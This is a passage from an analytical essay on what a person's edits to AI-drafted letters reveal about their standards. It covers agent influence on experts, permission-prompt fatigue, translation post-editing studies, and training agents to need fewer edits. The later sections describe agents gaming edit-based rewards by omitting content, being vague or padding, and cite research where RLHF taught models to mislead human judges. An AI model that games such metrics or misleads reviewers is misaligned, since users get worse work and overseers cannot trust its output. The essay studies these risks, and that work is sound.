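Participants in Baumler and colleagues' study already had a style before they saw a draft. But a person may form other parts of their standard only when a question comes up, and if an agent has already answered it, the person may adopt that answer.

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin) tested this with 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of an action. Each used Claude Code to find out whether an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommended extending or ending the programme. The work took about an hour, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news report.

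Participants had to make four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. One decision, described in *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), was whether to measure success by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the participant's agent would favour, but participants didn't know this. The agent's hidden instructions told it to argue honestly, never to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option.

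Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The agent's preference also influenced people who already had a view, making them 53 percentage points more likely to abandon the side they had taken. A separate coin flip set which final recommendation the agent would favour. This had a smaller effect of 17 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069), but the analytical decisions may have largely settled the recommendation by then. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's randomly assigned preferences alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

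Most participants remembered what they had decided, and more than half said the recommendation was more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. That weakens the registration, but it can't explain the main result, because the agent's preferences were still random. A more serious limitation is that the cooperative didn't exist, and an analyst whose reputation depended on the recommendation might have argued more.

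Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes judgment calls as questions that experts settle by their own experience and values. The surveyor's unwritten rules are similar. If her agent blames the drains, she may well accept that and remember it as her own view, but she might also have accepted a draft that blamed the tree. Either draft would have an edit count of zero, which would not show that it matched what she thought beforehand.

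Such a draft may still contain a departure, depending on how she came to agree with it. If the agent pointed out a damp patch she had overlooked, and she would stand by the new explanation on careful review, she has learned something and the draft meets her standard. If she went along with it, but would have blamed the tree after an hour with her own notes, the draft still contains a departure. Herdağdelen and colleagues say their study can't distinguish persuasion from going along. Asking her wouldn't settle it either, since people in both situations may describe the conclusion as their own.

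A careful review doesn't fully solve this problem, because the draft has already influenced her. A cleaner test is for her to write down her own conclusion before she sees the draft. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends this for people who supervise AI agents, partly because people agree with a system's decision more readily when they see it before forming their own. But it takes extra work, which the surveyor asked for a draft to avoid.

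### Fatigue, habit and deadlines

Tiredness and hurry make the other causes worse. A tired person notices less, finds each edit more of an effort, and probably questions the draft less. Tiredness and hurry are worth considering separately because they vary with the time of day and the length of the queue rather than with the draft, so the same letter can get five edits on Tuesday morning and none on Friday night.

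Most of the recent evidence comes from programmers approving the actions of AI agents. Before a coding agent runs a command that could change something on the computer, it may show a *permission prompt*, which the programmer approves or refuses. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are harmless, so users would probably approve most of them even if they read every prompt, and the rate can't show how many prompts they read.

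Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The drop fits fatigue or habit, but even early on, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so most of the failure must have some other cause. The testers were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so approving a bad command had no consequences for them. Some may not have known enough to recognise the danger. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was announcing that an automated check would replace most prompts by default. That check blocked 89% of the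 same commands.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read agents' permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. The researchers think the true share who became less careful is higher because the answers were self-reported.

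The interviews show how habit and hurry differ. One participant worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another described having three hours to deliver something and reading none of the code, but testing it before it shipped. The first seems to have drifted into approving requests without deciding to, while the second chose to check the result instead of the code.

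Neither person's approvals are strong evidence of what they want from the agent. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, and that software shouldn't treat it as evidence of a lasting preference. The same caution applies to a run of unedited letters. If the surveyor sends ten in a row containing "please do not hesitate", a system that learns from her record might infer that she likes the phrase.

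People relax more about some things than others, though. In the survey, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at unexpected ones. This roughly fits the cost-benefit rule, since people pay most attention where an error would do the most harm. It suggests that a tired surveyor would keep checking prices and dates after she had stopped improving the tone.

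### Signs that someone has stopped reading

Mitchell and colleagues propose several warning signs that a reviewer's attention is slipping:

- Review time falls while the approval rate stays the same.
- Review time doesn't increase as the agent's work becomes more complex.
- The reviewer disagrees with the agent less and less often.
- The reviewer no longer asks for more information when the stakes rise.

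These signs are proposals, and each has an innocent explanation. A reviewer gets quicker with practice, and may disagree less because the agent has improved. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse to judge staff.

Falling review time is a better sign of careless review for permission prompts than for letters. When people approve 97% of prompts from the start, the approval rate can barely rise, so only the time can change much. A surveyor who stops reading her agent's letters carefully will spend less time on them and edit them less, but both would also fall if the agent had got better at writing them.

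Comparing letters within a single day helps distinguish fatigue from improvement in the agent. The agent is unlikely to improve between two o'clock and five, so if a user spends half as long on similar letters by five and makes half as many edits, she is probably tired. Reading speed provides another check. Most adults read around 240 words a minute, so if she sends a 240-word letter eight seconds after opening it, she can't have read it all, and the lack of edits isn't evidence that it met her standards. Even when she had enough time to read a letter, she may not have read it carefully.

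Users who automatically approve more of an agent's work don't always supervise it less. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes Anthropic's analysis of millions of interactions with its agents. New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users.

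Anthropic interprets this as a change of method. New users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to step in later, while experienced users let the agent work and stop it when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and the reasons for interrupting partly support it. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Others were that the agent was slow or doing too much (17%), or that the user already had enough help to carry on alone (7%).

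The figures don't show that experienced users catch as much as they would by approving each step. An agent that runs freely gives its user more chances to interrupt, so interruptions would increase somewhat even if the user paid no more attention than before. The figures also compare users with different levels of experience, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the beginning.

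The surveyor might also make fewer edits because she had given the agent a standing instruction, such as never to put a price in a first letter, and not because she had stopped caring.

### From approving commands to editing text

People may not edit letters the way they approve commands. A permission prompt offers two main choices, and refusing holds up the work. The surveyor can edit only part of a letter, fixing the date but leaving the closing formula, and still send it on time. Fatigue may therefore show up as fewer edits per letter, and only sometimes as none.

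People see far more approval prompts than drafts, and almost all the prompts are harmless. After dozens of safe commands in a row, a programmer expects the next one to be safe too. Clinicians who used AI-drafted replies had to change nearly all of them, which gives them a reason to keep reading. If agents improve until only one draft in thirty needs a change, reviewing drafts may come to feel much more like clicking through prompts.

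Ownership probably also affects whether people edit. The surveyor's letter is finished work that goes out under her name, whereas a command is a step towards something else, and most programmers never look at it again. The surveyor can also judge a sentence by reading it, but a programmer may not know what an unfamiliar command will do.

Judging by Anthropic's own figures, the type of material seems to make a difference. The same group of users refused 3% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed before starting work. A plan is prose about the whole task, and in that respect it is much closer to a letter than a command is. Some of the difference must be because plans more often contain something to object to. But people who reject two plans in five can't be approving everything out of habit.

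The studies of permission prompts also test whether people catch danger, which is much the same for everyone, so they can't show how often someone lets through a phrase that only that person dislikes. A tired surveyor might stop noticing such phrases before anything else because they matter least. Or she might keep noticing them the longest because, after twenty years, they still annoy her as soon as she sees them.

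## Edits made for reasons other than the person's standards

People sometimes edit text that already meets their standards, which makes an edit count too high, just as silent acceptance makes it too low. The surveyor did this when she replaced "recommend" with "suggest". Anyone using her edits as evidence of her standards first has to work out why she made each one.

### Reasons for an edit

The table gives seven common reasons, with an example of each from the surveyor's letters.

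| Reason | Example | Evidence about her standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain error | She corrects the date of her visit from 14 to 12 March | Yes, but any surveyor would do the same |
| Personal rule | She deletes the price from a first letter | Yes |
| New information or a changed mind | Mr Hale rings to say that a plumber surveyed the drains last month, so she cuts the recommendation | No |
| Client's or employer's rule | She adds a sentence on liability that her firm requires | Only if she would keep the rule elsewhere |
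| Arbitrary choice between equals | She changes "recommend" to "suggest" | No |
| Automatic reformatting | Her letter template turns "12 March" into "12/03/2026" | No |
| Wish to make the text feel her own | She rewrites an opening sentence that she had no objection to | Usually not |

Some of these verdicts depend on the details. If the plumber's report was in the file the agent read, recommending another survey was an error. A change of mind can also be permanent. Suppose she asks for a two-page report, then decides one page is enough. The cut doesn't count against the draft, but if she now wants all her reports to fit on one page, it is good evidence of what she will want next time.

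Edits that follow an employer's rule are hard to classify because the surveyor won't send a letter that breaks the rule. O'Brien points out that what counts as an "essential" fix may differ between organisations. An agent that writes for the surveyor at this firm needs to know the rule, but it can learn it from the firm's style guide, and she may drop the required sentence on liability when she leaves.

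Edits made to make a text feel like one's own are the hardest to identify, because they look like ordinary improvements in style. One sign is that the person changes every draft, and would do so even if the agent opened with the sentence she wrote last time. But if her rewrites all went in the same direction, such as towards plainer openings, she would probably be following a rule she had never put into words.

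### Changing text that was already correct

Translation researchers have measured how often people edit text that has nothing wrong with it. Koponen and Salmi (2017), in *Post-editing quality*, analysed five translation students' corrections to a Finnish machine translation of a BBC page on how readers can send in material. The students were told to keep as much of the machine's wording as possible, and to change the structure of a sentence only if its meaning was wrong or unclear. The researchers then judged whether each edit was correct and whether it was necessary. They counted an edit as necessary if the Finnish would have been ungrammatical, incomprehensible or inaccurate without it.

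The students edited 679 words, and 235 of those edits (34%) were correct but unnecessary. Another 36 were unnecessary and introduced an error, which brings the unnecessary share to 40%. The researchers judged most insertions (84%) necessary, but most word-order changes (80%) and deletions (70%) unnecessary. Most deletions removed subject pronouns, which are optional in Finnish.

Koponen and Salmi used only the texts to judge which edits were unnecessary, so their judgments don't show why the students made those edits. Finnish, for example, has a singular and a plural "you", and the plural is also the polite form. The draft mixed the two, partly because the researchers had assembled it from the output of three translation systems. When students made the forms consistent, the researchers counted the changes as unnecessary because each sentence was correct by itself. That follows from the students'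 instructions, and the researchers say that consistency would matter more in a full edit. But few people would want to publish a page that keeps switching between the two forms, so many of these edits probably did correct departures from the students' own standards.

Koponen, Salmi and Nikulin (2019), in *A product and process analysis of post-editor corrections*, extended the analysis to 33 students, including the original five, and reported the three systems separately. One was rule-based, which means it relied on grammar rules and dictionaries. The statistical and neural systems had learned from existing translations. The last column of this table is calculated from their counts of necessary edits, whether or not the edit succeeded:

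| System | Edits per 100 words | Share of edits that were correct but unnecessary | Necessary edits per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 44.9 | 61% | 16.1 |
| Neural | 42.6 | 35% | 26.7 |
| Statistical | 42.2 | 26% | 30.1 |

The rule-based system was slightly the worst of the three by total edits. Counting only necessary edits reverses the ranking and makes it easily the best. Most of the difference comes from pronouns. The neural system kept only four of the text's 31 subject pronouns, while the rule-based system spelled out all of them and always used the plural "you". Students deleted many of these pronouns and changed many of the plurals.

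The right ranking depends on what the count is for. A company that only needs correct Finnish should prefer the rule-based system. Someone whose name goes on the text may find the rule-based system's stilted style harder to accept than a few wrong word endings, so the total number of edits may be a better guide for them. Koponen and colleagues suggest that when nearly all post-editors make the same unnecessary change, they may be trying to make the text more readable.

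Experienced translators still make such edits. For the doctoral thesis *Translating the post-editor*, de Almeida (2013) had 18 people, nearly all with years of translation experience, correct machine-translated software documentation, eight in French and ten in Brazilian Portuguese. De Almeida calls a change *preferential* if the sentence would have been grammatical, intelligible and accurate without it. Preferential changes made up 24.6% of the items recorded for French and 15.6% for Portuguese, but those items include errors that people overlooked. Of the changes people actually made, about 28% in French and about 18% in Portuguese were preferential.

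Individuals made between 9 and 95 preferential changes on the same 74 English segments. The person who made 9 also overlooked 60 necessary corrections, more than anyone else in the study. In Koponen and Salmi's study, the student who edited least accounted for more than half of the errors that the five students missed. An editor who makes few preferential changes may be disciplined or may not be reading closely.

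### When preferential edits are the best evidence

Most of this literature treats preferential edits as a fault in the editor. De Almeida lists making few of them as one mark of good performance. In *Translation Revision and Post-editing*, edited by Koponen, Mossop and colleagues, Jean Nitzke and Anne-Kathrin Gros call preferential edits "over-editing". Koponen and colleagues describe a scheme by Robin (2018) that sorts a reviser's changes by motive. Changes that follow the rules of the language or the client's brief are compulsory, those that make the text communicate better are optional, and those that come from the reviser's own preferences are "pointless".

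Preferential edits take up a client's time, sometimes introduce errors, and make a translation system look worse than it is. But they can be the best evidence of one person's standards.

Of the surveyor's five edits to her letter, only the corrected date is clearly essential under de Almeida's definition. The pleasantry, the price and "can confirm" were all grammatical, intelligible and possibly accurate. A researcher who removed preferential edits would therefore keep the one change that any surveyor would make and discard the three that follow this surveyor's own rules.

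An edit is informative about a person to the extent that other people wouldn't have made it. Only one of the 33 Finnish students changed *miten* to *kuinka* (both mean "how"), which Koponen and colleagues call a clearly individual preference. The edit is a promising clue to that student's taste, but a single edit can't show whether the student always avoids *miten* or just happened to type *kuinka* that day. Preferential edits include both rules and whims, so keeping all of them is no better than discarding all of them. If all were kept, the edit to "recommend" would count against the draft as much as the edit to the price.

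A more recent scheme at least allows for improvements to correct text. Bodart, Piette and Lefer designed it for teachers who mark students' work, and describe it in *The Machine Translation Post-Editing Annotation System (MTPEAS)*. The teacher first tags the errors in the machine's draft. If a student then edits a passage with no tagged error, the teacher decides whether the edit adds value, makes no real difference or introduces an error. An edit that adds value counts in the student's favour.

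Sorting edits this way can reveal differences that a total count doesn't show. Scourneau and De Faria Pires (2026), in *BlAInded by Fluency*, applied the scheme to 12 students' edits of a newspaper editorial that GPT-5 had translated in two styles. The students who received the more idiomatic version seemed to make fewer edits, but they also left more errors in place and made fewer successful corrections. With six students per version, the result is only suggestive, but the lower count was evidently not entirely due to a better draft.

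The scheme would work for the surveyor if she, rather than the teacher, decided what adds value. A teacher might well think that a letter about repairs is more helpful with a price in it, but only the surveyor can say whether deleting the price was an improvement by her own standard.

### Telling a rule from a whim

An edit is more likely to follow a rule if the person makes it in similar cases, can state the rule, and would make the same edit weeks later.

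Recurrence is the easiest to check, because it needs only her past drafts and final versions. Suppose her records show this, with invented figures:

| Edit | Drafts where she could have made it | Times she made it | Times she made the opposite edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a price from a first letter | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Delete "please do not hesitate" | 20 | 6 | 0 |
| Change "recommend" to "suggest" | 20 | 5 | 4 |

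Her edits to the price obviously follow a rule. She changed the closing formula and "recommend" about equally often, but she never adds the formula to a letter that lacks it, whereas she swaps "recommend" and "suggest" in both directions. Even when she is often too busy to enforce a rule, the edits she does make for it all go one way, so the direction of her edits is a better sign of a rule than their frequency.

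The researcher also needs to take care over which letters count as "like cases". She deletes prices from first letters and leaves them in formal quotations. If the researcher groups all her letters together, she might appear to delete 9 out of 30 prices and to have no firm view on including them.

A recurring edit can still be a habit. She may change "which" to "that" every time without thinking, yet be happy to sign a letter with "which" in it, so it helps to ask her. People can generally label their own edits when given categories. In the study *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), writers who improved AI-generated text had to assign every edit to one of seven types, and they confirmed that the list was complete. An office worker won't do that for every letter, but might answer a question about one edit in twenty.

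Her answer is more useful if it predicts something. If she says "I never put a price in a first letter", her other first letters can confirm or contradict it, but "it sounded better" gives nothing to check. This matters because people readily come up with reasons after the fact, as the statisticians in the previous section did when they defended choices their agent had steered them towards. If she can't give a reason, that is only weak evidence that the edit was a whim, since she has never put many of her rules into words.

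Asking her again weeks later comes closest to the careful review that defines her standard. A researcher could show her the draft's sentence and her own, without saying which is which, and ask whether she would sign each one. If she would sign both, the original edit was an arbitrary choice or a habit. If she rejects the draft's sentence, it departed from her standard. The question has to be whether she would accept each sentence, because she could slightly prefer "suggest" and still be content with "recommend". The delay gives her time to forget what she wrote. For a similar reason, de Almeida checked the thesis's classification of edits three times, at least a month apart.

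### Comparing one person's count with another's

People differ in how many errors they catch and how much correct text they change, so the same number of edits can mean different things for two people. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (June 2026) show how large this effect can be in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*. They asked two groups to correct French machine translations of research abstracts about language technology. One group was 16 researchers in that field, who were encouraged to work on their own papers. The other was four translators, a category that also included linguists, teachers and students of translation.

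The translators' average HTER was 8.0%, and the researchers' was more than 10 points higher. Read as a measure of fit, this would mean that the drafts suited the translators far better. But the averages cover partly different texts, and a closer look at 24 translations that both groups had corrected suggests another explanation. The table shows what annotators found in them:

| | Researchers | Translators |
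|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 255 | 194 |
| Errors changed but not fixed | 30 | 33 |
| Errors left alone | 68 | 131 |
| Correct text replaced with other correct text | 99 | 49 |
| Correct text made wrong | 33 | 26 |

On these texts the researchers made 417 changes and the translators made 302. Just over half of the difference comes from errors that the researchers fixed and the translators missed. The translators left nearly twice as many errors uncorrected. Most of the rest of the difference comes from the researchers replacing text that was already correct.

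Minder and colleagues offer two explanations. Translators learn to make only necessary changes, and these translators may have lacked the specialist knowledge to recognise a wrong term. The researchers may also have cared more about the wording, since many of them were presumably editing summaries of their own work. With only four translators, one person's habits could also have shifted the average substantially.

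All of these explanations could apply in an office. If the surveyor changes 20% of the words in her drafts and a new colleague changes 8%, the agent may suit the colleague better, or the colleague may not yet recognize a wrong diagnosis. The two counts aren't enough to determine which explanation is right. As with editing time, comparing the surveyor's count with her own earlier counts is safer, though her knowledge and habits can also change.

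### Twenty edits from one morning

Suppose the surveyor corrects six letters in one morning. The drafts total 900 words, and the record shows 20 edits. Sorted by reason, with the words counted as in Levenshtein distance, they look like this:

| Reason | What changed | Edits | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain error | A date, a house number, a surname and a unit of measurement | 4 | 4 |
| Personal rule | Two pleasantries cut from letters with bad news, a price cut, "can confirm" changed to "think", and "Please notify your insurer" added | 5 | 21 |
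| New information | An appointment moved from Monday to Tuesday, and a nine-word recommendation cut after a client's phone call | 2 | 10 |
| Employer's rule | A 12-word sentence on liability added to two letters | 2 | 24 |
| Arbitrary choice | "Recommend" to "suggest", "suggest" to "recommend", and "large" to "big" | 3 | 3 |
| Automatic reformatting | "12 March" to "12/03/2026" in three letters | 3 | 6 |
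| Making it her own | "Further to our conversation" to "As we discussed yesterday" | 1 | 4 |
| Total | | 20 | 72 |

In total, she made 20 edits and changed 72 words, or 8.0% of the drafts' length. Only the edits that fixed plain errors or applied her personal rules are evidence that the drafts fell short of her standard. There were 9 of these, and they changed 25 words, or 2.8%. If the aim is letters she can send from this particular firm, the sentences on liability also count, which brings the total to 11 edits and 49 words, or 5.4%.

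Sorting edits by reason can also change the trend. Suppose that a week later she makes 14 edits to six similar letters, and 12 of them correct errors or follow her rules. The raw count has fallen by 30%, perhaps because someone fixed the template, but the number of departures from her standards that she corrected has risen by a third.

Sorting the edits takes judgment, and some will be sorted wrongly. In the 2019 Finnish study, two assessors with written guidelines agreed on whether an edit was necessary about 90% of the time. At that rate, they would disagree about two edits in 20. Here, "big" and "As we discussed yesterday" could both come from a preference for plain words. If she confirms that, they count as personal rules, and the total rises from 9 edits to 11. Language models can sort changes to code by purpose about as well as a second person can, but programmers usually attach a message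 to each change, and the surveyor's edits come with no explanation.

If those two edits were whims, she made four edits to passages that already met her standard, including the two swaps between "recommend" and "suggest". Those four edits raise her false-edit rate, the share of such passages that she changes anyway. Removing them corrects only the overcounting, because the count still omits the departures from her standard that she missed or left alone that morning.

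## Training agents to need fewer edits

A developer can use the surveyor's edits both to score the agent's last letter and to change how it writes the next one. The usual goal is to minimize total editing over time. This helps her if fewer edits mean better drafts, but an agent can also receive fewer edits because its drafts have become harder to correct or because it writes less.

### Putting a person's preferences into words

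Gao and colleagues developed a learning setup called PRELUDE and a method for it called CIPHER. In PRELUDE, each round of ordinary use also trains the agent. The agent writes a draft, the user edits it, and the round is scored by the Levenshtein distance between the two versions, counted in tokens (words or parts of words), where lower is better. CIPHER keeps notes on the user and leaves the language model unchanged, because retraining a model for every user would be expensive and could undo the effects of its safety testing.

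With the surveyor's letters, CIPHER would work like this:

1. She asks for a letter about Mr Hale's wall. CIPHER has no notes on her yet, so the model writes what it would write for anyone.
2. She edits the draft and sends it.
3. CIPHER asks the model which preference would best explain her edits. The answer is a short description, such as "no pleasantries or prices, cautious about causes".
4. CIPHER saves the description with a list of numbers that represents the content of her request.
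5. She asks for a letter about a damp cellar. CIPHER finds the past requests whose numbers are most similar, and the model merges their descriptions into one.
6. The merged description goes into the instructions for the new draft.

Searching for similar requests matters because preferences depend on the occasion. A single description for all her letters would handle prices wrongly in either first letters or formal quotations. She can also read the descriptions and correct them.

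Step 3 has an exception. If she changes little or nothing, CIPHER saves the description it has just used, as though she had confirmed it. Gao and colleagues did this because a model asked to explain almost no edits will output that the user has no preferences. But this reinforces any mistake she leaves uncorrected. If CIPHER has wrongly recorded that she likes a courteous closing formula, it saves another copy of that record each time she is too tired to delete "please do not hesitate".

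Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on two tasks of 200 rounds each, summarising documents and writing emails from notes. The documents came from five sources and the notes from four, and the user had a different hidden preference for each source. For example, summaries of news articles had to suit young children, and emails about personal problems had to be short and informal, with no closing.

GPT-4 played the user in the main experiment, which had no human participants. It also wrote the drafts and inferred the preferences. As the user, it first assessed whether a draft matched the hidden preference, and edited the draft only if it didn't. The researchers added this step because GPT-4, when simply told to edit, always changed something, even in drafts that already matched.

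The table shows total token edits over 200 rounds, averaged over three runs. MPNET and BERT are two ways of turning a request into numbers, and both CIPHER rows use the five most similar past requests.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description for all documents | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Five similar past edits shown as examples | 38,560 | 32,405 |
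| CIPHER with MPNET | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| CIPHER with BERT | 35,811 | 8,391 |
| True preference supplied | 6,573 | 1,851 |

The better version of CIPHER for each task cut editing by just under a third for summaries and by 73% for emails. That closed about 37% of the gap between learning nothing and knowing the true preference (last row) for summaries, and 78% for emails. Using one description for everything led to more editing of summaries than learning nothing, probably because a strong preference applied to the wrong document takes many edits to undo.

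CIPHER's descriptions of the hidden preferences were often roughly right. For film reviews, the preference was a direct, concise question-and-answer style, and by round 199 CIPHER was describing it as "Concise, Structured Q&A with Whimsical Clarity". The preference didn't call for whimsy, but the word also appears in CIPHER's notes on another type of document and may have carried over from there.

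In a check with real people, three participants edited 20 texts. Their total edits averaged 211 tokens for CIPHER's texts and 98 for texts that GPT-4 wrote from the true preference. But the researchers told the participants which style to prefer, so even this check didn't test whether CIPHER can learn a standard that someone already has but has never written down.

### Three kinds of training data from one edit

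A developer with enough data can instead retrain the model, and Misra and colleagues studied how to do this with edits. They define the *edit cost* as the edit distance between a draft and its final version. In their experiments, they calculate it as the word-level Levenshtein distance divided by the length of the draft, so the surveyor's letter to Mr Hale would have an edit cost of 0.26.

That one letter gives a developer three things to train on:

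- **An example to copy.** Supervised training makes the model more likely to produce her final version, word for word, when it gets the same request.
- **A preference pair.** She turned the draft into the final version, so she presumably prefers the final version. Training on pairs makes the model favour the final version over the draft.
- **A cost.** A second model can learn to predict the cost of any draft. Reinforcement learning, which makes a model repeat whatever earned it a good score, can then push the agent towards drafts with a low predicted cost.

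To prove anything about these methods, Misra and colleagues had to assume something about how people edit. Their main assumption is the *balance equation*, which compares any two versions of a text, A and B:

chance that she turns A into B ÷ chance that she turns B into A = how often the ideal agent writes B ÷ how often it writes A

Suppose the ideal agent would write "I think" nine times as often as "I can confirm". If she changes 45% of the "can confirm"s she meets to "think", she should change only 5% of the "think"s to "can confirm". The equation allows for whims and mistakes, as long as she is more likely to change a phrase to the one she prefers than the reverse. She changes "recommend" to "suggest" about as often as she changes "suggest" to "recommend", so the ideal agent would use the two words about equally. She sometimes deletes "please do not hesitate" and never adds it, so the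 ideal agent would never write it.

Misra and colleagues define the ideal agent as the one that keeps a user's expected edit cost low without straying too far from the original model. Suppose a user wants her letters to include a line about the insurer, which the original model tends to leave out. If she never notices when the line is missing and never cuts it when it is there, letters with and without it have the same edit cost, so the ideal agent keeps leaving it out. Those letters are worse by her own standard, but her edits don't show it.

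### When the user fixes only some of the faults

Misra and colleagues also compared thorough editors with less thorough ones on the same two tasks, again using a language model as the user. A *strong user* edits each draft to meet every preference for that type of document. A *weak user* edits each draft to meet only some of those preferences, chosen at random each time. The same perfect draft would satisfy both, but the weak user takes longer to reach it.

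The researchers collected 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails from each kind of user, and trained a small model on each set. They then had a strong user edit 200 new drafts, whichever user had supplied the training data. The table shows the average edit cost, so lower is better:

| Training method | Summaries, strong-user data | Summaries, weak-user data | Emails, strong-user data | Emails, weak-user data |
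|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Supervised | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

For summaries, supervised training on a strong user's data nearly halved the editing effort, while training on a weak user's data hardly reduced it. The weak user's result varied a lot between runs, though. When a different language model did the final editing, the effort score was 0.86 with no training, 0.77 with the weak user's data and 0.49 with the strong user's. So the weak user's edits probably taught the model something, but much less than the strong user's did. For emails, the gap was small.

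Supervised training copies the whole final version, including everything the user left alone. In the surveyor's last 20 letters that contained "please do not hesitate", she deleted the phrase six times and left it in 14 times. A model trained to copy her final versions learns to write it about 70% of the time. In preference pairs, which compare each draft with its final version, the phrase appears in both versions of those 14 letters and largely cancels out. In the other six pairs, the preferred version omits it. More letters wouldn't fix the copying model, because it can get no closer to her standard than her final versions are.

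Training on preference pairs made the summaries worse than no training when the data came from a strong user. Models trained this way tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to trim the output. Combining the two methods worked far better for summaries. The system in the last row tracks how much editing each trained model's output needs during use and favours the model that needs the least, while still trying the others now and then. Its results were rarely the best but were always close to the best.

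Learning from edits is easier in the experiment than it would be in an office. The weak user skips different preferences each time, so every preference appears somewhere in the data, whereas the surveyor always skips the same ones. If she never adds the line about the insurer, no pair favours it, and the preference method fails too. The experiment also had a strong user do the final editing, which exposed what the weak user had let through. In the surveyor's office, she would both supply the incomplete edits and measure the result, so an agent that had copied her oversights would get a good score.

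### Does a heavier edit mean a worse draft?

Misra and colleagues assume that more edits mean a more deficient draft. Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, tested something close to this on PRELUDE. They split each hidden preference into parts, gave different agents every possible subset of the parts, and checked whether agents with a better description of the preference also had lower edit distances. The correlation was −0.43, which is in the expected direction but weak. Edit distance also varied substantially between drafts written from the same description.

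Some of the weakness comes from the accuracy score for the descriptions, which can't distinguish a partly correct description from a perfect one. When Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues replaced edit distance with a language model that judged how well each text showed each preference, the correlation with the same accuracy score was no stronger, at 0.42.

They then built their own test, in which the user and the agent write separately from the same material and nobody edits anything. Edit distance had almost no relationship with the quality of the description (0.01 on the old accuracy score and −0.11 on a better one), while the figures for the language model judge were 0.39 and 0.73. They treat this as a reason to drop edit distance. The result may instead reflect the difference between TER and HTER again, because this test measures edit distance from a text that the user wrote independently.

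CIPHER's results also don't support the idea that a falling edit cost proves that the agent understands the user better. For summaries, the version that used BERT and only the single most similar request had the most accurate descriptions but the highest edit cost of the four versions. For emails, the version with the lowest edit cost had the least accurate descriptions. Each version had only three runs, so these results could be due to chance.

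All these simulated users also edit every draft they find unsatisfactory, which removes the main reason a poor draft might get few edits. Even so, the yes-or-no step loses information. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues point out that a draft matching 65% of the preferences can pass just as a perfect one does, and once it passes, nothing pushes the agent to improve. The evidence supports the assumption as roughly true on average for people who correct thoroughly, but it doesn't justify treating every drop in editing as an improvement.

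### Shorter, blander and padded drafts

One cheap way to lower the cost is to leave things out. Suppose the agent is unsure whether the surveyor wants a nine-word sentence recommending a drain survey. If it includes the sentence and she doesn't want it, she deletes nine words. If it omits the sentence and she does want it, she adds nine words, but only if she notices the gap. Say she notices one time in three, which makes the average cost of a wrong omission three words. If *p* is the chance that she wants the sentence:

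- including it costs 9 × (1 − *p*) on average
- omitting it costs 3 × *p* on average

Including the sentence reduces the expected editing effort only when *p* is above 0.75. An agent that gave both mistakes equal weight would include it whenever *p* was above 0.5. When *p* is between 0.5 and 0.75, training the agent to minimize editing effort removes sentences that she probably wanted, and it removes more of them the less often she notices omissions.

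An agent can also avoid edits by being vague. "Several factors may have contributed to the crack" is hard to fault but gives Mr Hale almost no information. She might let it stand on a busy day, whereas she would have stopped to correct a definite claim about the drains.

Dividing by the length of the draft creates the opposite incentive, to write longer drafts. If the agent added 46 words of harmless background to the letter to Mr Hale and she left them in, her 14 word edits would fall from 26% of the draft to 14%, even though the draft had all the same faults.

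GitHub has met both problems with Copilot. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company first optimised for the highest acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also measures how many accepted characters stay in the code. An early version of its reinforcement learning had the opposite problem, producing long suggestions with too many comments, so the company added a penalty for unnecessary comments. A busy programmer has little reason to delete these, because they don't stop a program from running.

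### Faults that are harder to see

Training might also teach an agent to make mistakes that people don't catch. The best-known evidence is a 2024 experiment on approval rather than edits. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models against automatic scores that imitated human approval. People then judged whether the models' answers were correct, with three minutes for a question about a long story and ten minutes for a program. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The judges got worse:

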